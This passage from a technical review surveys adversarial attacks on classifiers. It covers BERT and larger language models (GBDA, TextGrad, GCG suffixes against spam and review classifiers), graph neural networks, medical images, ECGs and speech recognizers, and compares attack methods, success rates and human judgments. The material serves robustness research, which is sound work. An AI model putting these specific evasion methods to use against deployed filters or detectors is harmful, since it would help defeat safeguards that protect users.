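The margin in the first term is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, plus a constant κ, or zero if that total is negative. Once a wrong class leads by κ, this term is zero and the attack optimizes only the other two terms. The second term is the negative log-probability that a language model gives the text. The third uses BERTScore, a similarity measure that compares tokens by their context-dependent vectors. It matches each original token to the most similar token in the altered text and gives rare tokens more weight.

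GBDA has given the classifier only mixtures up to this point, so it now draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the classifier gets wrong.

The main target was BERT, a language model that developers fine-tune for tasks such as classification. In 2021, GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News, a set of news stories on four topics, from 94.2% to 2.5%. An earlier attack, BERT-Attack, had reduced it to 10.6%.

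*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses no gradients. It masks each word in turn to find which ones most affect the classifier's output, then replaces those words with others to which a second copy of BERT assigns high probability in that position. On AG News, it changed 15.4% of the words, or six to seven in an average story of 43 words, and queried the classifier 213 times per story.

The two attacks were probably tested on different copies of BERT. GBDA's results table gives an original accuracy of 95.1%, compared with 94.2% for BERT-Attack, and its figures for BERT-Attack match those that Li and colleagues had already published. This hardly affects the comparison, since relative to each attack's own starting accuracy, the success rates are about 97% for GBDA and 89% for BERT-Attack.

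Access to the model matters more. GBDA used BERT's gradient, while BERT-Attack used only BERT's output scores. When Guo and colleagues computed the probabilities on GPT-2 instead and tried the resulting texts on BERT, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. This result is only slightly better than BERT-Attack's, although this version of GBDA needed only BERT's labels, not its scores.

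GBDA does not limit the number of words it changes, and some of its published examples may not be classifier errors. In a story about the growth of the computer market, it changed "PC Market" to "PC Index" and "personal computers" to "personal consumers". The classifier's label changed from science to business, and a reader might well agree with the new label for the altered story.

### TextGrad

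An attacker has to decide which words to change and what to change them to. *TEXTGRAD* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assigns separate probabilities to these two decisions. Each position has a probability of being changed, and these probabilities can add up to at most the word budget, which was 25% of the words in the text. A language model suggests up to 50 replacements for each position, and their probabilities add up to 1.

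Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. It draws 20 texts from the current probabilities.
2. It computes the gradient for each text and averages the results.
3. It moves both sets of probabilities along this average and projects them back onto their limits.

The projection of the position probabilities works like the L1 projection in PGD. It limits only the expected number of changes, so a single draw can exceed the budget unless the attack rejects draws that do.

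Unlike GBDA, TextGrad passes only real tokens to the classifier. Its loss combines the gap between the logits with a penalty for replacements that make the text less fluent. After 20 steps, it samples 20 texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it restarts, up to ten times.

Hou and colleagues compared success rates against BERT in 2022, using AG News and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews:

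| Attack | Uses gradients | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | yes | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| TextFooler | no | 82.8% | 59.4% |
| BERT-Attack | no | 86.4% | 62.4% |
| Greedy search | no | 87.8% | 60.4% |
| BBA | no | 86.0% | 74.7% |
| GBDA | yes | 85.7% | 70.3% |
| TextGrad | yes | 93.5% | 74.5% |

HotFlip, greedy search and TextGrad all took replacements from the same kind of language model, so the differences in their results come mostly from how they search. HotFlip, which estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient, did much worse than greedy search, which tests replacements directly. TextGrad, which follows an average gradient over many steps, did better than both.

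BBA, which uses a statistical model to choose its next query, did as well as TextGrad on AG News without using gradients. Its altered stories were also more fluent, with a perplexity of 147 compared with 303. TextGrad succeeded more often against two other language models, with 75.2% of the stories against RoBERTa and 85.1% against ALBERT, compared with 66.0% and 55.6% for BBA.

Some of TextGrad's advantage comes from restarting. Without restarts, its success rate on AG News was 68.9%, lower than the rates for BBA and GBDA. A single start runs the classifier about 420 times, and most of those runs also compute a gradient, while the gradient-free attacks could make up to 2,000 queries in total.

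The settings had an even larger effect. GBDA succeeded on about 97% of AG News stories in its original study but on 70% in the study by Hou and colleagues, who gave similarity the highest weight in the original range because lower weights produced poor texts. BERT-Attack's success rate also fell, from 89% to 62%. The 2.5% accuracy originally reported for GBDA therefore depends heavily on how much the attack could alter the text.

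### Enforcing meaning and grammar

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, which replaces important words with others that have similar vectors. The paper reported that these replacements preserve meaning, grammar and the label a person would give. In 2020, Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and TextFooler averaged 3.28. For half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

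The team then made TextFooler's checks stricter. They raised the minimum word-vector similarity from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. They chose the two similarity thresholds using human ratings, and the average rating rose to about 4 ("agree"). The table shows TextFooler's success rate against BERT on three sets of reviews and what happened when the team removed one strict check at a time.

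| Reviews | Original checks | All strict checks | No word-vector check | No sentence check | No grammar check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% | 15.0% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% | 5.8% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% | 11.6% |

The word-vector check reduced success the most, and the grammar check had almost no effect. A better search did not make up for the stricter rules. On the Rotten Tomatoes reviews, a genetic algorithm used about 160 times as many queries but raised success only from 10.6% to 12.0%.

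These low rates do not prove that BERT is robust to changes that preserve meaning. Strict thresholds reject some good replacements, and the attack could only swap single words. An attack that rewrites whole sentences might find errors that this one missed. Morris and colleagues tested only gradient-free attacks, so it is unclear how far the success rates of GBDA or TextGrad would fall under the same constraints.

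### How people judge the altered texts

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge more than 3,000 texts. The texts were reviews of at most 50 words, and the adversarial ones came from nine word-replacement attacks that had fooled a sentiment classifier. The study covers no gradient attack because HotFlip was incompatible with the classifiers.

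Each participant first saw five altered and five original reviews in random order, and never saw both versions of the same review. They labeled each review as positive or negative and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. The table shows the results for four of the attacks, for all nine together and for the original reviews.

| Texts | Correctly labeled | Suspected of alteration |
|---|---|---|
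| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% |

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the adversarial texts in a different class. But participants also mislabeled 11% of the originals, so the attacks probably account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

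BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE all take replacements from a language model trained to fill in missing words. Words that fit the context can include opposites of the original word, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. TextFooler preserved labels better, possibly because it uses word vectors designed to keep opposites apart, but its changes were still easy to notice.

Li and colleagues found a smaller effect in 2020, when three people correctly labeled 91% of original film reviews and 85% of altered ones. These reviews were much longer, so a few replaced words probably mattered less. Human accuracy also fell by only 7.5% to 10.5% on the film reviews that Yang and colleagues altered in 2018.

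In the 2023 study, attacks changed up to 40% of a text. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the share changed and how often people chose the right label, but texts with more changes looked more suspicious. An L0 budget, which limits the number of changed words, may therefore help to hide an attack without ensuring that the true label stays the same.

The study's results on grammar may be reversed. According to the paper, people were more suspicious of texts without grammatical errors, and they reported fewer errors in texts with more changes, although a grammar checker found more errors in those texts. But the question on the questionnaire was whether the text followed grammar rules. If the analysis counted "yes" as reporting an error, that would explain both results.

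TextGrad did worse than any attack in the 2023 study, although it filters out known antonyms. Hou and colleagues took 100 sentences on which both TextGrad and BAE had fooled the classifier and asked four people to label the altered versions. The annotators' labels matched the original for 43.5% of TextGrad's texts and 39.75% of BAE's, whereas random guessing would match about 50%. If the sample is typical, TextGrad's 93.5% success rate on SST-2 falls to about 41% when only texts that keep their original label are counted. Hou and colleagues did not report how often the same annotators labeled the unaltered sentences correctly.

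### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent tests include much larger classifiers and attacks that add text instead of replacing it. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters to classify spam, film reviews and other texts in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024; conference version 2025). They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier had classified the original text correctly.

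The gradient attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. It uses the gradient to shortlist token swaps, then tests them on the classifier and keeps the best. BEAST, which uses no gradients, adds 25 tokens one at a time. It samples likely continuations from a small language model and keeps the seven most promising versions of the text at each step.

Howe and colleagues describe BEAST as the weaker attack, even though it adds more tokens. Its additions are more fluent, however, and in a small test they got past a filter that rejects high-perplexity text. Neither attack changes the original words, so the true label usually stays the same, which the team checked by hand on a sample. A person would probably notice ten unrelated tokens at the end of an email, but no person reads the email when an automatic spam filter classifies it.

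Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in a family but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Research on word replacement now also covers attackers who see only the classifier's final label. *PivotAttack* (2026) studies this setting and still lists HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as the main gradient attacks. *SEP-Attack* (2026) notes that query attacks often succeed but need more queries than a real system is likely to allow. An attacker could avoid many of these queries by computing the changes on another model, as Guo and colleagues did with GPT-2.

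*WADBERT* (2026) compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks on a detector of malicious web requests. A2T-MLM, which uses gradients to rank words, had a higher success rate on both datasets than TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and CLARE, which do not use gradients. BERT-Attack's altered requests had sentence similarities of 0.92 and 0.97, but this does not guarantee that a web server could still read them or that they would still carry out the web attack.

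## Results on graph classifiers

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. Its adjacency matrix has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. A graph neural network classifies a node using its own features and its neighbors'. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), each layer averages a node's features with its neighbors', then applies weights and an activation function. With two layers, a paper's predicted topic depends on the words in papers up to two citations away. Other networks combine the features of all the nodes to predict one label for the whole graph.

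Most attacks flip edges, meaning they add new edges or remove existing ones. The budget usually limits the number of flips, which is the L0 norm of the change to the adjacency matrix, counting each pair of nodes once. Researchers often state this limit as a percentage of the existing edges. In a global attack, all the attacked nodes share one budget, whereas in an attack on photographs each image has its own.

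### The PGD topology attack

CoraML, a citation graph that several of these studies use, has 2,810 papers and 7,981 citations. A 5% budget lets the attacker flip 399 of nearly four million pairs of papers. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, made it possible to choose these flips with PGD by giving every pair a number s between 0 and 1. A missing edge has weight s, and an existing edge has weight 1 − s.

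After each gradient step, the attack applies a version of PGD's L1 projection that also keeps each pair's s between 0 and 1. Suppose a step gives three pairs the values (1.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the budget is one flip. Subtracting 0.4 from each value and clipping to [0, 1] gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

Finally, the attack treats these values as probabilities and draws 20 sets of flips. In the example, each draw has a 21% chance of flipping both of the first two pairs. The attack discards any draw that does so because it exceeds the budget. It keeps the draw that causes the most errors within the budget.

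The table shows the share of test papers that a GCN mislabeled in 2019 when each attack could flip 5% of the edges in two citation graphs.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| Random flips that separate papers on the same topic and link papers on different ones | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy, one flip at a time by gradient | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD with the usual loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
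| PGD with a Carlini and Wagner loss | 27.8% | 37.1% |

The gradient clearly helped to choose the flips, and relaxing all the edges together worked better than choosing flips greedily. PGD still raised the error rate by only about 7 to 10 percentage points.

### Random blocks for large graphs

The PGD attack stores a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. It needs about 20 GB for PubMed, a graph of 19,717 medical papers. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, avoid this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which considers only a random block of pairs at a time:

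1. It draws a block of pairs and sets their flip probabilities to zero.
2. It takes a gradient step on these pairs and projects the probabilities onto the budget.
3. It keeps the pairs whose probability is above zero and replaces the rest with new random pairs. If more than half the block is above zero, it keeps only the most probable half.
4. After a set number of rounds, it stops replacing pairs, refines the probabilities and draws the final flips.

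Memory use depends on the block size. The attack never examines most node pairs in a large graph, but it can degrade the classifier without finding the best possible edge flips.

Geisler and colleagues also changed the loss, because cross-entropy wastes a shared budget on nodes that the network already misclassifies. With two classes, lowering the correct label's probability from 0.10 to 0.05 raises cross-entropy by 0.69 but causes no new error. Lowering it from 0.55 to 0.45 causes an error but raises cross-entropy by only 0.20. They instead used the hyperbolic tangent of the highest wrong logit minus the correct one, which changes fastest when the two logits are equal and levels off on either side.

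On CoraML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, slightly below the 66.2% that ordinary PGD reached. A greedy version that also uses random blocks reduced it to 62.2%. On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, flipping about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges.

Attacks on single nodes succeeded more often. When the attacker could flip half as many edges as the target node had, PR-BCD changed a GCN's predicted label for 65% of the selected nodes in CoraML and all of them in arXiv, a graph with 169,300 nodes.

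### Attacking graph transformers

In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, whether or not an edge joins them. The edges affect the result through other calculations, many of which have no useful gradient. For example, Graphormer looks up a learned vector for each whole-number degree (the number of neighbors a node has), so it has no vector for a degree of 2.3.

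*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) replaces parts of graph transformers with continuous versions that give the same output as the originals on any real graph.

| What the network uses | Continuous version |
|---|---|
| A vector for each degree | a blend, so a degree of 2.3 takes 70% of the vector for 2 and 30% of the vector for 3 |
| The number of steps between two nodes | an edge with probability p has length 1/p, so an unlikely edge rarely shortens a path |
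| Attention between linked nodes only | each link's attention weight is multiplied by p before normalization |
| Eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix built from its edges and degrees | a first-order estimate of how the eigenvectors change |
| Probabilities of random walks | no change beyond fractional edges |

The eigenvectors caused the most trouble. Their signs are arbitrary, and their gradients become unstable when two eigenvalues are nearly equal.

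The team ran PR-BCD on five relaxed transformers, with 125 steps and 20 final draws. On Reddit Threads, where models recognize discussions from the pattern of replies, the gradient attack was far stronger than a random search with the same number of model evaluations. The exception was the Spectral Attention Network (SAN). Flips computed on a GCN fooled it more easily than flips computed from its own gradients, which the eigenvector estimate may have made too noisy.

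The team also attacked classifiers that detect fake news from retweet graphs, by adding users to the graphs. Changes amounting to 2% of the edges could halve a transformer's accuracy. The GCN was more robust than some of the transformers on this task, but on a set of synthetic graphs it was less robust than all of them at small attack budgets.

### Errors in the edge gradient

Liu and colleagues (2022) identified two sources of error besides the change in the gradient during a flip. The first is the network's random starting weights. When they retrained a network 500 times, the gradients for two edges averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, but the ranges overlapped, so a single training run could rank the less useful edge first. The second is noise in the node features. Random changes with a standard deviation of 0.001, too small to matter for classification, made the edge gradient fluctuate.

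The team corrected for all three errors by averaging gradients over several points between 0 and 1, over noisy copies of the features and over earlier rounds of the attack. With a 5% budget, the corrected attack lowered accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points more than the best previous attack, averaged over four graphs and two kinds of network.

This was a poisoning attack, in which the victim trains on the altered graph, so the result applies only partly to test-time attacks, where an attacker with full access to the trained network does not have to guess its weights. The small gain suggests that a more accurate gradient for each edge does not solve the whole problem, because even an exact value for each flip ignores how flips interact.

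### EvA and the cost of searching

In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) found such interactions around every CoraML node they examined. Sometimes two flips each lowered the loss on their own but raised it together. Their evolutionary attack therefore uses no gradients. It keeps 1,024 lists of flips, combines and randomly alters the better ones, and repeats this 500 times. It scores each list by the network's accuracy and directs new flips at nodes that the network still classifies correctly.

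The table shows a GCN's accuracy on CoraML, which was 81.1% before the attack. The budget is a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes.

| Budget | PR-BCD | EvA | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 76.4% | 74.8% | 1.6 |
| 2% | 73.2% | 69.0% | 4.2 |
| 5% | 66.5% | 53.0% | 13.5 |
| 10% | 58.5% | 42.0% | 16.5 |
| 20% | 47.2% | 35.4% | 11.8 |

Akhondzadeh and colleagues report an average gap of about 11 points across all their experiments. Much of EvA's strength comes from scoring lists by accuracy. When it used the usual loss instead, it was a weaker attack than PR-BCD, leaving accuracy at 68.8% on CoraML at a 10% budget. But EvA did almost as well with PR-BCD's loss as with accuracy, so the search also matters.

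The gap between EvA and PR-BCD depends on how the network is trained. In the experiments above, the network never saw the test nodes during training. When it trained on the whole graph, without the test labels, the two attacks were within about two points of each other at budgets of 15% and 20%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prefer the first setup because a network that has seen the whole graph could resist any attack by memorizing the original edges.

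EvA's default settings require 512,000 evaluations of altered graphs, compared with 600 gradient steps for PR-BCD. The difference in running time is much smaller, because EvA can join many altered graphs into one large graph and evaluate them together. On PubMed, the two attacks did about equally well when each had less than a minute. EvA kept improving with more time or memory, while PR-BCD hardly improved. An outside attacker querying a real system could rarely submit half a million graphs, a limit EvA's developers acknowledge.

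PR-BCD also outperformed EvA in some tests. It changed the labels of more individual nodes with a single flip, although with up to ten flips it failed on 16 CoraML nodes and EvA failed on two. On arXiv with a 1% budget, PR-BCD reduced accuracy to 66.3% and EvA to 66.9%. EvA reduced it to 61.1% when the attacked nodes were split into groups and attacked one group at a time. Splitting the nodes also improved PR-BCD, but it still left accuracy higher than EvA did.

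Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, replace the gradient and the search with a formula for changing node features. They treat a GCN as linear by dropping its activation functions, and limit the L2 size of the total change. The best attack then moves every node's features in the one direction that the network's combined weights amplify most. The size of each node's change is proportional to the square root of its degree plus one, so a node with 15 neighbors moves twice as far as one with three.

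The features in Cora and Citeseer record only whether a word is present, so the attack converts this solution into whole flips between present and absent. It beat two gradient-based attacks in all 20 comparisons and ran up to about 70 times as fast as one of them, Nettack. The attacker still needs the network's weights or those of a similar network.

### When a flip changes the true label

Few people could tell from a list of citations whether a paper's true topic has changed, which makes altered citations harder to check than altered photographs. The risk of such a change is greatest for nodes with few neighbors. Suppose that a paper is four times as likely to cite a given paper on its own topic as one on another topic, and that its words favor topic A over topic B by 2 to 1. If its only citation is to a paper on A, the odds are 8 to 1 for A (ignoring the papers it doesn't cite). Replacing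 that citation with one to a paper on B takes two flips and makes the odds 2 to 1 for B, so a classifier that changes its answer to B is correct. If the paper had cited nine papers on A and one on B, the same two flips would leave the odds at more than 8,000 to 1 for A.

In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on synthetic graphs. They generated labels, features and edges from known probabilities, so they could compute each node's most likely label before and after an attack. They count an altered graph as adversarial only if the network classified the node correctly before the attack and the attack changes the network's answer but not the most likely label.

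For most nodes, the usual perturbation budgets allowed many graphs in which the most likely label had changed. Every network tested still predicted the old label for some of these graphs, an error called over-robustness. A standard evaluation counts these predictions as correct, so a considerable part of the measured robustness was error. Including such graphs in an evaluation can therefore make a network look weaker or stronger than it is. Over-robustness can be measured exactly only where the label probabilities are known, although similar patterns appeared in real graphs.

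*AHSG* (2024) uses the same test to compare attacks. On its synthetic graphs, the reference classifier labeled 92.4% of the nodes correctly before any attack. AHSG, which is designed to preserve a node's main meaning, changed fewer of the reference classifier's answers than the other attacks.

No comparable check exists for the CoraML results above. One would be useful because both EvA and PR-BCD made most of their flips on nodes with few neighbors, where the true label is easiest to change.

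### Rules about degrees, trees and molecules

One partial remedy is to forbid flips that raise a node's degree by more than half. Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested both attacks with and without this rule. The table gives a GCN's accuracy at a 15% budget.

| Graph | PR-BCD | EvA | PR-BCD with the rule | EvA with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 52.7% | 37.7% | 60.1% | 54.2% |
| PubMed | 49.3% | 40.5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

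The rule weakened EvA more than the gradient attack, and on PubMed the gradient attack did better under the rule, although the paper describes EvA as consistently better. Part of EvA's advantage therefore came from flips that the rule forbids. Degree rules also do not guarantee that labels stay the same. Gosch and colleagues point out that an attacker can rewire an entire graph by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges, without changing the degree distribution.

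Retweet graphs have a stricter rule. They must be trees because each retweet has one source. Foth and colleagues enforced this by reducing every altered graph to a tree. They also added only real users from other graphs in the dataset, so the new nodes had genuine features.

Each atom in a molecule can form only a limited number of bonds, so adding an edge to its graph may describe a substance that cannot exist. Foth and colleagues left molecules out because they saw little practical reason to attack molecule classifiers. According to *PEANUT* (2026), attacks on the related task of predicting a molecule's numerical properties are comparatively underexplored.

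## Results on audio, medical and other sensor data

Sensor signals are nearly continuous, like photographs, whereas a citation graph can change only by whole edges. Sensor signals therefore help show whether gradient attacks work less well on tables and text because those data are discrete and bound by rules, or because they are not photographs. On digital files, the standard attacks work on most sensor signals much as they do on photographs. Hiding the change from a person is harder, and making it survive when the sound is played aloud and re-recorded is harder still.

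### Medical images

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) ran ordinary PGD against three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in retinal images, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in close-up pictures of skin. The attack took 20 steps with an L-infinity limit of 0.02, which is about five of the 256 brightness levels if pixels run from 0 to 1. The black-box version used the gradient of a separately trained network with the same architecture.

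| Images | Accuracy before | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-ray | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

The retina and skin images are color photographs, so the X-rays are a better test of PGD outside photography, and it did just as well on them. Finlayson and colleagues judged the changes imperceptible but did not have a panel of doctors compare the images. The attacker also needs access to the digital file before the classifier reads it.

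*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found medical images significantly more vulnerable to attack than everyday images. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarizes the two proposed reasons: medical images are full of fine detail, and networks designed for everyday images may be larger than medical tasks require.

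Newer medical imaging models are still vulnerable. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), models given standard fine-tuning to answer questions about medical images fell to 25–26% overall accuracy under PGD. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) computes a single perturbation on one tissue-image model and tests it on seven. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) tests small networks with perturbation budgets of 1/255 to 8/255, and cautions that FGSM and ten-step PGD are a stress test, not a full assessment of robustness.

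### Time series

In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) attacked a network on all 85 datasets of the UCR archive, which include engine noise, household electricity use and light spectra of food. With an L-infinity budget of 0.1, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. On spectra of Spanish and French ham, BIM reduced accuracy from 80% to 21%. At least one attack lowered accuracy on every dataset except one, where the network had started at 30%. The altered series also reduced the accuracy of a second network, by 38.2% for FGSM and 42.8% for BIM.

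Short series were harder to attack. In the plotted example from the shortest series, which had 24 readings of electricity demand, the attack needed a budget of at least 0.3. This fits how linear scores behave, since the same L-infinity budget can change the score less when there are fewer features.

All these attacks changed recorded measurements. A trader trying to pass off cheap Robusta coffee as Arabica would have to tamper with the spectrum file, because treating the beans would not let the trader control each reading.

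According to *GENADA* (2026), FGSM, its iterative version and PGD are still the standard gradient attacks on time series. *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data* (2025) finds that standard attacks leave artifacts that are easily visible when the series is plotted, and adds a term to the attack's objective that makes the change look more natural. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) reports that a combination of data-augmentation methods gave better protection than adversarial training with PGD.

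### Heart traces without sudden jumps

An electrocardiogram shows the heart's voltage as a line, and doctors know what shapes that line can take. PGD moves each reading up or down independently of its neighbors, so the change can jump from −10 to +10 between one reading and the next. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* that this creates square-edged steps that a heart does not produce.

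Their remedy is to smooth the change before adding it to the trace:

altered trace = original + average of five smoothed copies of θ

θ is a list of adjustments, one per reading. Each copy replaces every entry with a weighted average of the entries around it, over windows of 5 to 19 readings. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, a jump from −10 to +10 becomes −10, −5, 5, 10. PGD adjusts θ using the gradient of the loss, which is computed after smoothing. A weighted average cannot be larger in magnitude than the largest entry in it, so an L-infinity limit on θ also limits the change to the trace.

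The target was a 13-layer network that sorted single-lead ECG recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. It was 88% accurate on the three heart-rhythm classes. The smoothed attack made the network misclassify 74% of the test traces it had originally classified correctly. Two specialists compared 250 pairs of original and altered traces and, on average, judged that both traces belonged to the same class in 246.5 pairs. If those pairs are typical, counting only attacks that preserve the diagnosis lowers the success rate from 74% to about 73%. The same correction more than halved TextGrad's success rate on film reviews.

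The specialists also tried to pick out the altered trace from each of 100 pairs. They were right 95% of the time for plain PGD and 62% for the smoothed attack, compared with 50% for guessing. Most people surveyed in *ECGadv* (2019) likewise found changes limited by a smoothness measure less noticeable than changes limited by the L2 norm. Cardiologists in that study gave the altered traces the same labels as the originals.

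More recent work looks for one change that fools a classifier on many patients. Jia and Liao (2025), in *SCAR*, found that a limit of 10 microvolts, normally small enough to go unnoticed, was too tight for such a change because heartbeats differ so much between people. Their attack also smooths the change over time. *CPR* (2025), a paper on defenses, calls smoothed attacks a severe threat and says the high-frequency noise from plain PGD is easy to detect.

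None of this work took a new measurement from a patient. Han and colleagues came closest by adding random noise to their altered traces, which still produced adversarial examples for 87.6% of the traces they had successfully attacked. They smoothed the noise and kept the total change within the budget, so a second recording could be a harsher test.

### Loudness instead of pixel distance

A speech recognizer makes a long series of classifications. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a network that gives a probability to every character 50 times a second. A decoder then turns these probabilities into text. The attack had to produce a chosen sentence with no spelling mistakes.

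Carlini and Wagner measured the change by its loudness relative to the recording:

relative loudness in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(largest change / largest value in the recording)

The distortion measure is still an L-infinity norm, but it is taken relative to the recording's peak and expressed in decibels. At −20 decibels the largest change is a tenth of the peak, and at −40 it is a hundredth. The attack adapts an earlier L2 attack on images by adding a limit on the perturbation's loudness and lowering that limit after each success.

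The attack was tested on 100 recordings, with ten wrong target sentences for each. It succeeded every time, and the added noise averaged −31 decibels relative to the recording, or about 1/35 of its peak amplitude. An improved loss, which stopped optimizing characters that already matched the target, lowered the average to −38 decibels, but those examples were reliable only against a simple decoder that takes the most likely character at each moment. Making the network transcribe nothing was easier (below −45 decibels), and making it transcribe classical music as speech was harder (−20 decibels). FGSM could cause misspellings but could not produce a chosen sentence, because the loss soon stopped falling along the direction of the first gradient.

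A loudness limit allows as much noise in a silent pause as in a shouted word, although the noise is far easier to hear in the pause. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses auditory masking, the tendency of a loud sound to hide quieter ones at nearby frequencies. The attack first finds a small change that works under an L-infinity limit. It then drops that limit and penalizes only the part of the change that rises above the level the recording would mask.

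This attack also succeeded on all 1,000 recordings, against a different recognizer called Lingvo. Listeners reported background noise in 19% of the clean recordings, 23% of the masked examples and 66% of the examples made by the 2018 method. When they compared a clean recording with an altered one, they called the two identical 76% of the time for masked examples and 24% for the 2018 examples. They called two copies of the same file identical 85% of the time.

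### Passing the gradient through a spectrogram

Many audio classifiers first convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each frequency is in each short window of time. An attacker can run an image attack on this grid, but the altered grid may not match any possible sound. The windows usually overlap by half, so the windows just before and after a given window together cover the same stretch of sound. No recording can therefore produce a grid that shows a steady note in one window and silence in the windows on either side.

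Carlini and Wagner compute the gradient through the conversion from waveform to spectrogram and perturb the waveform itself, which has 16,000 samples per second. The resulting spectrogram therefore always comes from an actual audio file.

*Deep Learning and Music Adversaries* (Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen, 2015) describes an attack that alters a recording's spectrogram, then repairs it so that it matches a real waveform. After each gradient step, the attack combines the altered magnitudes with the original recording's phase (timing information), rebuilds a waveform and computes a new spectrogram from it. If the new spectrogram differs too much from the original, the attack blends the two. This can make the result slightly inconsistent, because a mixture of two valid spectrograms may not match any waveform. On a collection of Latin music, the attack reduced one genre classifier's accuracy from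 63% to 3%. The researchers could hear the changes, but found them minor and the music otherwise the same.

An attack on a spectrogram keeps some of its effect even when the attacker converts the spectrogram to sound only afterwards. Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, reduced a music classifier's accuracy from 81.87% to 12.09% by altering spectrograms. A second network, which takes raw audio as input, fell from 78.29% to 27.91% accuracy on waveforms rebuilt from the altered spectrograms.

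Rebuilding the audio can also be a defense. *WaveGuard* (2021) converts incoming audio to a compressed spectrogram and back, which distorts the waveform enough to disrupt an attack but keeps the speech intelligible.

### Playback and re-recording

Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Even slight random noise made them fail. The attack could produce examples that survived such noise, but the change to the audio had to be about 10 decibels louder, or about 15 decibels louder to survive MP3 compression.

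To prepare for real rooms, Qin and colleagues averaged the gradient over many simulated rooms with different echoes. In new simulated rooms, the attack hardened this way succeeded 63–65% of the time, while the 2018 attack and their own masked attack succeeded 0% of the time. Adding masking to the hardened attack lowered its success rate to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the examples. None of these examples worked fully in actual playback. *Imperio* (2019) used the same idea against Kaldi, a partly neural recognizer, and succeeded in real rooms. Simulated echoes gave more robust examples than echoes measured on site.

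Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, shows that it is still hard to make a speech recognizer transcribe a chosen sentence from audio played through a loudspeaker. The attack used more than 700 simulated rooms, random time shifts and a filter that imitates cheap loudspeakers and microphones. Protopopov played each altered recording ten times through a portable speaker to a laptop. The best recording produced the exact target sentence four times, and none of those made without simulated rooms produced it. Four successes in ten plays are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 70%.

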